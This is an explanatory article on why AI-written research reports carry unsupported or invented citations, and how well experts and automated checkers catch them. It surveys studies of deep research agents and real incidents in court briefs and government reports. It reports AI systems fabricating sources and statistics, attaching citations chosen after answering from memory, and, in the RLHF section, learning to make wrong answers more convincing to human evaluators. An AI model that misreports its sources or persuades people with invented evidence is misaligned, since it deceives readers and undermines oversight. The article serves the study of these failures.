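Human annotators labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q in the same way, and the judge chose the same label for 76 per cent of them. The rates below are therefore approximate.

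| System | Component's output | Number tested | With an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Snippets from single pages | 189 | 3.8% |
| | Summaries of several pages | 192 | 62.0% |
| | Researcher's notes | 200 | 70.8% |
| | Plan | 121 | 22.0% |
| | Orchestrator's text | 193 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Snippets from single pages | 110 | 6.4% |
| | Summaries of single pages | 110 | 0.9% |
| | Researcher's notes | 170 | 46.6% |
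| | Reporter's draft | 190 | 61.6% |
| | Orchestrator's text | 183 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summaries of single pages | 154 | 14.9% |
| | Researcher's notes | 200 | 50.0% |
| | Orchestrator's text | 176 | 92.5% |

Components that handled one page at a time made far fewer errors than those that combined several. Combining pages is a plausible cause, because the component has to keep track of which finding came from which page. But the components also ran on different models, and nobody tested the same model on both single and multiple pages.

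The type of error also changed between steps. Hallucinations accounted for 79 per cent of the errors in the AI-Q researcher's notes but only 31 per cent of the orchestrator's. In MS-Agent, their share fell from 92 per cent for the researcher to 78 per cent for the reporter and zero for the orchestrator, whose errors all involved citations. In both systems, the orchestrator ran on a stronger model than the researcher. TrajectoryKit used one small model throughout, and most of its errors were hallucinations at every step. The pattern suggests that weaker models invent more, but this too is an inference, since the study did not swap the models between roles.

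They also traced the unsupported sentences in the final reports backwards. The errors began with the orchestrator in 84.7 per cent of cases for AI-Q, 52.6 per cent for MS-Agent and all cases for TrajectoryKit. These shares probably overstate the orchestrator's role. Tracing started with the last component and stopped at the first failed test, so if the researcher and the orchestrator both got a sentence wrong, the error was attributed only to the orchestrator.

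Some causes were mundane. MS-Agent's components cite one another's notes by an internal code, and the orchestrator is supposed to replace each code with a web address, but some final reports still contained the codes, which mean nothing to a reader. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often attached invented, precise statistics to real sources that did not contain them.

### An invented detail that kept its citations

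An error can also enter a claim early and go uncorrected through every later step. In one AI-Q run, the search service summarized several pages about a new United States Space Force office for the region between the Earth and the Moon. The summary said that the office would put its tracking data into joint databases, although none of the pages mentioned this. The researcher's note repeated the claim and added the web addresses that came with the summary. The orchestrator then wrote that there were plans to integrate tracking data into shared databases, and cited three real articles.

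By the study's test, neither the researcher nor the orchestrator made a mistake, because each accurately reported what it received. But the final sentence cites three articles on the right subject, none of which supports the claim about databases.

Rewording can make an invented claim harder to spot. In another run, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on a Google service, including commands that do not exist, and cited the genuine documentation. The orchestrator condensed this into a vague remark about "managed capabilities" and kept the citation. A reader could have searched the documentation for a specific command and found it missing, but the vague version contains little to search for.

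### Writing from a plan without citations

AI-Q's planner searches the web before writing its plan, which by design has no citations. The orchestrator receives this plan along with the researchers' notes. MS-Agent writes its plan before any search, so any facts in it must come from the user's question or the model's training.

Suppose the plan for the Port Ellery report has a section headed "Ridership: up by about a third", and the orchestrator has no source to carry over. It could leave the figure out or ask for another search. It could also print the figure without a note, which would produce the exact ridership sentence the council officer sees. Or it could wrongly cite nearby material, such as the city's evaluation.

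The study includes a real example of the last outcome, although the uncited claim was in a researcher's note instead of a plan. The claim was that certain AI models can show which market variables they focus on. The orchestrator put a similar claim in the report and cited a scientific paper for it. The published error rates don't separate cases that began with a plan from cases that began with an uncited note, so it isn't known how often plans cause the problem.

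The study tested two remedies on AI-Q, using 50 questions. One was an instruction to the orchestrator not to use uncited information. The other replaced the notes from AI-Q's researchers with the snippets those notes were based on.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| With the instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |
| With snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |

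This is better evidence about causes than the error rates, because only one thing changed each time. It is still fairly weak, because the standard errors are two to four percentage points, so chance could account for much of the five-point gain in recall.

The orchestrator may have responded to the instruction partly by adding notes to sentences that still lacked full support. Uncited output fell from 48 to 13 per cent of its errors, while all citation-related errors fell only from 70 to 60 per cent. If these figures share the same base, the other two types of citation error rose from about 22 to 47 per cent. A note that doesn't fully support its sentence could be worse for readers than no note, because they can see when a note is missing.

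### How much of each source the model reads

Snippets and summaries leave out most of a page, and a model can't accurately report a finding it never saw. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied how much of each source a model could read, from the first 400 characters to the first 1,500. The model, which had 4 billion parameters and was small enough to run on a laptop, wrote cited briefs on 63 questions, each taken from the title and abstract of a recent research paper. It used papers it found by searching in half of the runs, and in the other half Chaganti supplied papers that the original researchers had cited. An automated judge then decided whether each cited source supported the claim.

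| Characters shown per source | Claims supported, papers found by search | Claims supported, papers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 44.6% | 36.7% |
| 800 | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| 1,200 | 57.2% | 52.4% |
| 1,500 | 58.1% | 58.0% |

The model and questions stayed the same in the experiment, so this model's citations became more accurate because it was given a longer opening extract. The gains were at least as large when measured with a second automated judge. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 extra characters.

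The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its position, because a longer extract from the start of a paper also includes material beyond the title and the opening of the abstract. Chaganti points out that separating the two would require extracts from the middle of each paper. The result also covers only one small model, and earlier research that Chaganti cites found that showing models more raw text made their citations worse.

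The supplied papers were better sources but, with 1,500 characters per source, they supported no more claims than the papers found by search. This fits the finding by Onweller and colleagues that cited pages are usually relevant even when they don't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues also found that support fell as agents searched more. Both results could be true if a model that collects more pages reads less of each one, but neither experiment tested this.

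The percentages in the table cover only claims with a citation. Like the sentence about ridership, between 51 and 64 per cent of the sentences in the briefs had no citation. That share fell slightly with longer extracts from the supplied papers, but not with papers found by search.

Chaganti also tried repairing shorter briefs after the model wrote them, by removing weak claims, rewriting them or moving their citations. Support rose from 44 per cent to between 66 and 69 per cent, partly because the repairs discarded relevant sources. The briefs had cited 39 per cent of the papers that the original researchers used, but after repair they cited only 27 to 30 per cent.

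### Real numbers with the wrong description

An agent can read a source in full and still attach its figures to the wrong thing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from a test in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent studies in the computational and physical sciences. The agents ran their own experiments, so their sources were the result files they had saved. An AI judge carried out the test's integrity check, and only 21 of the 135 papers passed.

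People often call such failures fabrication. To find out whether the numbers were invented, Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared a sample with the agents' files. Annotators saw each number in its sentence or table, along with the three closest entries from the files, and could open other files as well. They did not see the verdict of the program the team was testing. They labelled a number "traceable" if it appeared in the files for the quantity described, "wrong source" if it appeared only for something else, and "not found" if they found no entry that supported it.

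Excluding settings and other numbers that were not results left 211 claims. Of these, 158 were traceable, 47 had the wrong source and six were not found. The "four in five" figure is the share of unsupported numbers that had the wrong source, after weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers.

A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the claims, and agreement with the first annotator gave a kappa of 0.75. After the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules, the two agreed on 94 per cent of the claims, and kappa rose to 0.89. Both annotators belonged to the research team, so their agreement shows that the rules were clear enough to apply consistently, but not that outsiders would have labelled the claims the same way.

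In one paper, an agent reported a fidelity of 0.9992 (1 is perfect) for its proposed method. In the agent's files, that number is the result for the baseline, the simpler method that the new one was supposed to improve on.

Checking that a number exists in the files doesn't catch this error, because someone who searched for 0.9992 would find it. The files also contain so many numbers that almost any value will match something by coincidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to produce values that were certainly wrong, and 88 per cent of these still matched an entry somewhere.

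This also weakens the conclusion that most of the unsupported numbers were real results in the wrong place. A number the agent invented would have had a good chance of matching something by accident, and the annotators would then have labelled it "wrong source". One paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the number of operations in a quantum computation, and the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. The agent could equally have copied the wrong line or made the number up. Cases like the fidelity figure are much harder to explain as coincidence. The labels show that the paper and its files disagree, but the cause has to be inferred from how closely the matching entry resembles the claim.

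A better check has to compare descriptions as well as values. The team's program collects the words around a number in the paper, *C*, and the words in the label, line and file path of each matching entry, *E*. It then scores how much they overlap:

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

Here |*C* ∩ *E*| is the number of words in both sets and |*C* ∪ *E*| is the number in either. Dividing by the second number lowers the scores of long, general descriptions that would overlap with almost anything. The program accepts a number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and beats the scores of ten slightly different values. For example, one paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The highest-scoring entry was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the program did not accept the result.

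The program accepted 85 numbers, 78 of which annotators had judged traceable. But most of the numbers it rejected were traceable too, so a rejection means only that someone should check the number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents could avoid most of these errors by inserting values directly from their result files instead of retyping them, but they did not test this.

### Citations chosen after the answer

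In all these cases, the source and the claim disagree, but a post-rationalized citation, which a model adds after answering from its training, can fully support the claim. Wallat and colleagues derive two tests that a faithful citation should pass. Changing the relevant fact in the cited document should change the answer or how the model reached it, and adding irrelevant material should not move the citation.

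Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to give cited answers. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase. Then they asked the question again. If the model cited passages for their content, two or three stray words should not have changed its citations.

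When the altered passage came from a random document, the model cited it for the phrase in 12 per cent of cases. This happened in 55 per cent of cases when the answer already cited the passage for something else, and in 57 per cent when the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it. All three figures exclude the roughly one-third of cases in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer.

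According to the paper's abstract, up to 57 per cent of citations lack faithfulness, but this figure measures how often one model followed planted words, not how often it adds citations afterwards in normal use. The study also did not compare these results with answers to the same passages without the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with that comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from this answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article was still available.

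For passages that the search had found but the model had not cited, the planted words moved the citation in 9 to 15 per cent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages. The comparison with answers written without the planted words mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. If every citation of such a passage is counted, the rate is 100 per cent without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen these passages for being cited, and 79 to 90 per cent with them.

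Khan and Bhuyan also tested three agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it is unlikely to have missed a big improvement.

Even with the comparison, some of these citations may be legitimate. Once the researchers have added the words, the passage does contain them, so a model told to answer only from the passages could reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applied. Their experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but not that the model had answered from memory.

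### Changing the fact in the source

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the first of the two tests in *Cited but Unused*. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the passages it had read, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. The model should repeat the false number if it used the passages and give the original if it relied on memory. When they changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, for instance, one model still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages.

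Across six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the answers that could be classified came from memory. Among five models from one family, the largest had the highest rate and the smallest had the lowest. The rates also depended on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
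| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

If an altered passage dates a modern film to the nineteenth century, a model that rejects the date is using good judgement, and it may well have relied on the passage when the date was still plausible. The smallest change to the date is therefore the fairest test. An earlier version of the experiment gave rates about twice as high because the researchers had changed the text of the passages but left the correct dates in some of the titles.

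The four larger models attached a citation to 89 to 100 per cent of their answers from memory, about the same share as for answers from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues also found that automated support checks separated the two kinds of answer no better than chance. The researchers had removed the correct number from every passage, so the cited passage contradicted the answer and a good checker should have noticed. The result therefore shows that these particular checkers overlooked a changed number. The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with it, so the citation passes. That is true of ordinary passages but doesn't explain this result.

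None of these tests used a full deep research agent, but *Who is the Agent to Blame?* has an example that looks similar. AI-Q's orchestrator described a study of what Japanese consumers would pay for safer food, and included two points that were missing from its notes. Some of this material appears in the study it cited. The model may have picked up the material in training, in which case the cited page would support part of the sentence even though the model didn't get the information there.

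Facts that a model supplies from memory are riskier on obscure subjects. Abbas and colleagues cite research showing that models' memory works well for popular subjects but fails for rare ones. If a model supplies the Selljuk Empire's start date from memory, the date will usually be right even if the cited source doesn't support it, but a figure for bus ridership in a particular city is much less likely to be right.

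## Tests of expert reviewers and automated checkers

An unsupported ridership figure does little harm if a reviewer catches it before the council votes. To measure how often reviewers catch such claims, researchers need some claims that they already know are supported or unsupported. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a reviewer who approved a claim made a mistake.

### Experts checking reports in their own fields

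For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited doctoral students who had published as first authors in fields such as control theory, education and public health. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty, and three deep research agents answered them. The student then chose the report from each agent that they felt most confident checking, and judged about 40 claims in each. The students checked claims against the wider literature as well as the cited pages, so the test covers accuracy as well as citation support.

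Among the 621 claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers. They made 120 of these by introducing errors into sentences from the reports. The other 23 were narrow, cited statements that an AI model and then a person had checked against the source. This method requires little expertise, because confirming that an edit introduced an error is much easier than establishing whether an untouched sentence is right. About a month after the experiment, the students learned how the researchers had made the hidden claims and agreed with 142 of the 143 answers (99.3 per cent).

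The alterations imitated mistakes in real reports. One sentence credited a finding about mobile DNA in soil bacteria to Guo and others, and a finding about less mobile resistance genes to Forsberg and others. The altered version swapped the names. Both papers are real and on the right subject, so the sentence looked as well sourced as before. Another alteration changed a reported rate of one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.

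Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8 per cent). Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84 per cent, so a coin toss is the wrong baseline. Huang and colleagues don't give separate scores for altered and sound claims, but the students must have caught between 64 of the 120 altered claims (53 per cent), if they judged all 23 sound claims correctly, and 87 (73 per cent), if they judged every sound claim wrongly. They therefore missed at least a quarter of the planted errors, and perhaps nearly half.

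The students' full pay depended on passing hidden tests, so they had good reason to try hard. They also reported high confidence in their answers. But 15 reports at three per student implies only five students, so the figure is only a rough guide to how other experts would do.

### Auditing a proposed verdict

In each of three more rounds, an AI agent checked the claims and gave its reasons wherever it disagreed with the current verdict. The students accepted a change only if they found the agent's evidence stronger. They knew the agent could be wrong, but not how reliable it was. Their accuracy rose to 80.4 per cent in the first of these rounds, then to 85.3 and 90.9 per cent as the researchers brought in stronger agents.

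The published percentages for the first audit convert to these counts:

| Student's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Claims | Correct after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The students accepted 32 of the agent's 40 good corrections and only four of its 23 bad ones, so they were weighing the evidence rather than simply deferring to the agent. Together, they did better than either could alone. The agent by itself was right about 73 per cent of the claims.

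The last row, where the student and the agent made the same mistake, is more worrying. They had no disagreement to settle, and none of those 16 verdicts improved. An overseer who rechecks only the claims an automated checker disputes will likewise miss any mistake that both of them make.

The study had no comparison group that rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the improvement may have come from checking a second time. The students also knew the reports better by then. They spent 65.5 per cent of their total checking time on the first round and less than 6 per cent on the last. A rise of 20 points in one round seems large for rereading alone, but the experiment can't show how much of it the agent's evidence caused.

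Huang and colleagues also tested automated checkers on all 621 claims. Four that compared claims with short search results were right 52.5 to 58.5 per cent of the time, largely because they rejected supported claims when no single snippet contained the evidence. A general research agent adapted for checking scored 69.1 per cent but approved too many claims: 98.9 per cent of the supported ones and, judging by its other scores, roughly three-quarters of the unsupported ones. The team's own checker, which reads whole documents, scored 87.2 per cent with GPT-5. That score probably overstates its accuracy, because the students had settled the final verdicts partly by accepting this checker's arguments.

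### When an AI judge is more lenient than people

Most of the large audits of AI reports used an AI model to decide whether a source supports a claim. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared one such judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 15 researchers in AI and language processing. The researchers read 80 claims from AI-written reports, along with excerpts from the cited sources. They were to call a claim fully supported only if the sources backed every part of it.

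The judge and the researchers agreed on full support for 69 per cent of the claims. In 85 per cent of the disagreements, the judge approved a claim that the researcher did not.

Out of every 100 claims, the judge alone would approve about 26 and the researcher alone about five, so the judge's support rate is more than 20 percentage points higher. If an audit with this judge found that 80 per cent of claims were fully supported, these researchers would have put the figure just below 60.

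This can't be used to correct every audit. Another model or set of instructions could be stricter. Onweller and colleagues, for example, failed any claim their judge was uncertain about. Some of the disagreement came from unclear writing. The researchers often found claims from one system, Elicit, confusing, and agreement rose to 75 per cent when those claims were excluded. Hwang and colleagues don't report how often two researchers agreed on this task, so the remaining disagreements can't all be counted as the judge's errors.

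A judge may be more lenient towards some systems than others, and an audit could then rank them incorrectly. The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined ranked Elicit second of six systems on overall report quality, while human experts ranked it fifth. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the experts disliked how Elicit's reports had been reformatted for the study, which would explain part of the gap.

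A larger comparison also found an automated checker to be lenient, but it casts some doubt on the human assessors as well. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and trained assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology each rated 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage as full, partial or no support. They chose the same rating for 56 per cent of the pairs. The assessors found no support in 35 per cent of the pairs, and GPT-4o in only 18 per cent.

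Another person then rejudged a sample of 537 pairs and agreed more with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) than with the original assessors (0.07), though both values are low. One answer said that Taylor Swift had become less naive with age, and the cited passage quoted someone who called her "way less naive". The assessor chose "no support", while GPT-4o chose "partial support". GPT-4o may therefore seem lenient in some cases because people overlooked evidence in the cited passage.

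For another 4,165 pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's rating before giving their own, and exact agreement rose to 72 per cent. The assessors may have corrected their own oversights or just gone along with the rating. These pairs also came from different topics, which may have affected agreement. The study can't separate these explanations because it had no known answers like those in *DeepFact*.

Newer judges are not always lenient. In the *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), GPT-5 Mini had a precision of 0.815 and a recall of 0.814 on 1,000 pairs that people had already judged. Because the two are nearly equal, wrong approvals and wrong rejections roughly cancel out, so an average support rate could be about right even though nearly a fifth of the individual verdicts are wrong. That error rate is acceptable for comparing systems but much less so for deciding whether to print a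 particular figure. Results can also change greatly with the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave a sample of AI-written papers to a second judge, it passed twice as many as the first.

### Errors that automated checkers overlook

Some recent checkers detect planted errors very well. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), researchers pointed some citations at the wrong paper and broadened some claims beyond their evidence. AI auditors flagged every one of these errors in all three repetitions. They raised no false alarms about the unaltered citations and only two about the unaltered claims.

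*How Are Citations Wrong?* tested eight recent models on 1,453 citations, each shown with the relevant passage from its source. The paper gives the models scores of 92 to 97 out of 100 for telling correct citations from incorrect ones. Each score is the average of two F1 scores (which combine precision and recall), one for correct citations and one for incorrect ones. But elsewhere the paper gives F1 scores of only 0.78 to 0.86 for correct citations. Even if the F1 score for incorrect citations were perfect, the average could not exceed 93, so the 92 to 97 range is probably too high.

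The models were much worse at identifying what was wrong with a citation. F1 was between 0.28 and 0.53 for claims broader than their source, and between 0.19 and 0.43 for claims that the source supports only in part. A model can reject a citation for the wrong reason, so these scores don't measure how many such claims it would approve. But a reviewer who relies on the model's explanation could easily correct the wrong thing.

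In their written reasoning, the models also tended to correct a wrong name or a garbled term before judging the citation. A checker that does this might well miss the swapped names of Guo and Forsberg.

Checkers can also miss a claim because they fail to extract it. *GANDR* (2026) describes a tool that splits legal answers into single assertions and audits each one. Two law-trained annotators labelled 148 assertions without seeing the tool's verdicts. The tool had flagged 87.5 per cent of the assertions they questioned, and they agreed with 80 per cent of its flags. But the annotators saw only assertions the tool had extracted. If it had dropped the sentence about ridership while splitting up the paragraph, the test would not have counted the omission.

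### What a spot check can find

In a survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. Many reviewers will open a few notes and judge the report by those.

Suppose a report has 40 cited claims, four of them unsupported, and the reviewer checks five at random. The first check has a 36 in 40 chance of landing on a sound claim, the second then has a 35 in 39 chance, and so on. The probability that all five are sound is

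(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 0.57

The reviewer will therefore find nothing wrong 57 per cent of the time. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one unsupported claim, the reviewer would need to make 21 checks, covering more than half the report. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of unsupported claims.

| Unsupported claims out of 40 | Chance that five checks find none | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
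|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 38 |
| 2 | 76% | 31 |
| 4 | 57% | 21 |
| 10 | 22% | 10 |
| 20 | 2% | 5 |

Spot checks are good at exposing very bad reports but poor at exposing mostly sound ones.

Finding one unsupported claim is also much easier than finding them all. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching all four, the reviewer would have to check all 40 claims, because even a single unchecked claim has a 10 per cent chance of being unsupported. A spot check can give grounds for rejecting a report or reading it more closely, but it isn't enough to remove every unsupported claim.

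These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every unsupported claim they check. If they recognize only 60 per cent, which is within the range implied by *DeepFact*, the chance that five checks find no unsupported claims rises from 57 to 73 per cent. With 21 checks, it rises from 4 to 21 per cent.

A reviewer who samples by citation will never sample an uncited claim, however large the sample. In the paragraph about Port Ellery, the council officer could check all three notes without testing the ridership figure. To catch such claims, the officer would have to sample sentences instead of notes and work out which source, if any, supports each one. This takes longer because an uncited sentence has no note showing where to look. Huang and colleagues chose claims for the students partly by their importance to the report and partly by whether an AI checker flagged them as doubtful. This should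 find more errors per hour than random sampling if the flags are reliable.

### Training for approval

Reviewers' mistakes could also affect how AI systems learn to write. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically train a reward model to predict which answers people will approve, then train the AI system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people approve convincing but wrong answers, the system may learn to produce more of them.

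Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how well people could judge a language model's answers to questions about long passages. The model chose one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. They accepted 41.0 per cent of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1 per cent afterwards. With a second reward model, trained on general chatbot preferences, the figure rose from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent. The model's accuracy barely improved.

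The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the later inventions were more convincing. In one argument about open-access publishing, it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

For some time this was the standard evidence that ordinary training makes false support more persuasive. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) re-examined the study's code and found two serious problems. The reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage, so they could not reward an answer for being correct. The language model saw only the beginning of the passage, which for 86 to 88 per cent of the questions did not contain enough information to answer them. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve its score only by sounding correct.

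Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy then rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, and it no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. However, they tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluation. Nobody appears to have repeated that evaluation since with the corrected set-up.

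The human results still show that people in a hurry accept more wrong answers when the evidence for them looks better, but they no longer show that normal training leads to this. The flawed set-up still resembles one realistic case, in which an agent has read only the opening of each source and the people rating its reports never open the sources.

### Why reviewers miss errors

A reviewer might miss an unsupported claim because they lack time or expertise, because the sentence is ambiguous, or because they misattribute the claim to a nearby source. These causes have different remedies, so it matters which one applies.

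Time was clearly short in the study by Wen and colleagues, but everyone had the same three minutes, so the study doesn't show how much a longer limit would have helped. The *DeepFact* students had far longer and still missed many errors. The project took more than 400 hours of checking, or very roughly 15 to 25 minutes per claim in the first round. Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that a single hard claim could take hours and that attention faded over long sessions, but they didn't vary the time available either.

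Expertise appears to matter even within a field. In the same pilot, specialists in one branch of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when they checked a report on another branch. A second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without improving accuracy. Hwang and colleagues asked experts to reconsider passages when they disagreed with the AI judge about relevance. The experts gave way to the judge more often on questions near their field than on questions they had written about their own research. This is suggestive, but only five experts took part, and they judged relevance rather than whether a source supported a claim.

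Ambiguity explains some of the disagreement in the study by Hwang and colleagues, where dropping one system's confusing claims raised agreement by six points. But it explains very little of what the *DeepFact* students missed, because they later accepted the intended answer for all but one of the hidden claims.

None of these studies can isolate misattribution. A student who approved the sentence with the swapped names might have opened neither paper, opened one and assumed the other matched, or read both and forgotten which contained which finding. Only the last is a failure of source memory, but the recorded verdict is the same in all three cases. Huang and colleagues don't break down the students' results by type of error, so it's unclear whether swapped sources were harder to catch than changed numbers.

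It would help to give reviewers the Port Ellery paragraph with and without its notes, especially if they also had to mark the source passage that supports each claim they approved. A reviewer who named the city's evaluation as the source of the ridership figure but marked no passage in it would probably have inferred the source without checking the evaluation.

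## Published reports and papers whose false sources passed review

Outside experiments, nobody has a list of a report's errors, so readers find them only by checking. Lawyers, consultants, peer reviewers and a national cabinet have all failed to catch false sources.

### A court brief with an invented precedent

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, the retired judge Michael Wilner was serving as special master, someone to whom a court delegates part of a case. He had to decide whether the insurer could keep some internal documents confidential. On 14 April 2025, the plaintiff's lawyers sent him a ten-page brief with 27 legal citations. According to his order (US District Court for the Central District of California, 2025), about nine of the citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist.

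Wilner found two of the errors on the day he received the brief. One was a fabricated reference, *Booth v. Allstate*, with a quotation that strongly favoured the plaintiff. He searched the legal database Westlaw for its citation and name and found nothing. The other was a long quotation attributed to *National Steel Products*, a real decision. Wilner had to open the decision to discover that the quotation was not in it.

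The use of AI is established here because the lawyers described it in sworn statements. One of them used several AI tools to produce an outline, which he sent to colleagues at a second firm. They copied its research into the brief without knowing where it came from, and nobody at either firm checked it. When Wilner asked about the two errors, the lawyers sent a new version within hours. It left out the invented case and quotation but still had about half a dozen other errors.

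Wilner wrote that he "was persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by the cited authorities and looked them up to learn more, evidently without suspecting that any were false. He came close to putting them in a judicial order. He disregarded the plaintiff's briefs, denied the request for documents and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He remarked that the invented material was nearly right about the law, but he did not accept this as an excuse.

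### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. The department published the report in July 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed errors in it and alerted the media.

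A journalist's email of 22 August, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), lists several errors in Deloitte's report. The report cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. It cited one of them on five pages. Both titles began with "The Rule of Law and", as does the title of one of her real books. The report also cited an article by Carolyn Adams that apparently did not exist, and a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. The email alleged that Deloitte had used Carney's article to support a point about software design, although the article argued against overly restrictive welfare conditions. The released letters don't settle whether that complaint was fair. According to Fortune, the report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

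In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) confirmed that generative AI had caused errors in the citations. Shortly before delivery, its team had given AI tools a list of sources and some draft citations, with instructions to complete them in the right style. The team had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case, and the summary turned out to contain errors. The department had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code, but said Deloitte had not told it that AI caused the citation errors.

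If Deloitte's account is complete, sources can go wrong after the text is finished, when only the footnotes need tidying. A reviewer who had approved an earlier draft would have had little reason to reread the footnotes. Deloitte wrote in September that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some of the errors but not all. In October, its chief executive apologized and conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025).

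The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Deloitte also supplied a corrected report and maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. This may be true of findings based on the code analysis, but a reader can't confirm it from the corrected footnotes alone.

### Policy documents in the United States and South Africa

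In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health called "Make America Healthy Again". It cited more than 500 studies and other sources. *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist*, an article by the American news site NOTUS, identified seven that did not appear to exist. One was a study on the overuse of asthma drugs. A search for its exact title led only to the commission's report, and Harold Farber, listed as the study's lead author, said he had not written it.

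The reporters also contacted authors of real studies, and found problems that no search for a title would have exposed:

- The commission cited a review as evidence that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs. One of its statisticians replied that the review did not cover therapy at all.
- It cited a study about screens and children's sleep. The researcher replied that her participants were college students.

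Counts of the errors differ. PolitiFact describes four of the seven problem citations as non-existent and three as misrepresented. The BMJ's *White House scrambles to correct error strewn MAHA report* mentions two more non-existent papers, which The New York Times found.

The White House described the problems as formatting issues and replaced the seven references on the day NOTUS published its article. Kennard and Manto (2025) reported in *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* that five of the replacements were completely different references and two were real studies by the authors named in the invented ones. Officials said the substance of the report was unchanged. If so, they probably looked for studies to fit claims already written, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization when a model does it.

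In the accounts by NOTUS, PolitiFact and the BMJ, no official confirms the use of AI. But many of the citations originally contained a tag that OpenAI's software leaves in text, and officials later deleted the tag. It is good evidence that somebody used AI on some of the references, but it doesn't show that AI wrote the report or invented the missing studies.

South Africa's draft national AI policy had a more formal review. The country's Cabinet approved the draft before the government published it on 10 April 2026, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources*. The news outlet News24 then found that at least six of the references were invented. Johan Fourie, an economic historian who helped with the checks, searched for three of them and found none. News24 could not establish how many were invented in total, because failing to find an obscure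 work doesn't prove that it was never written.

The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the whole draft on 26 April. He called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation", as quoted in Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026). This is an official inference that has not been confirmed. The department later suspended two officials. TechCentral reports that the home affairs department had also suspended two officials over AI errors in a different policy document, which Cabinet had also approved.

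### KPMG's case studies

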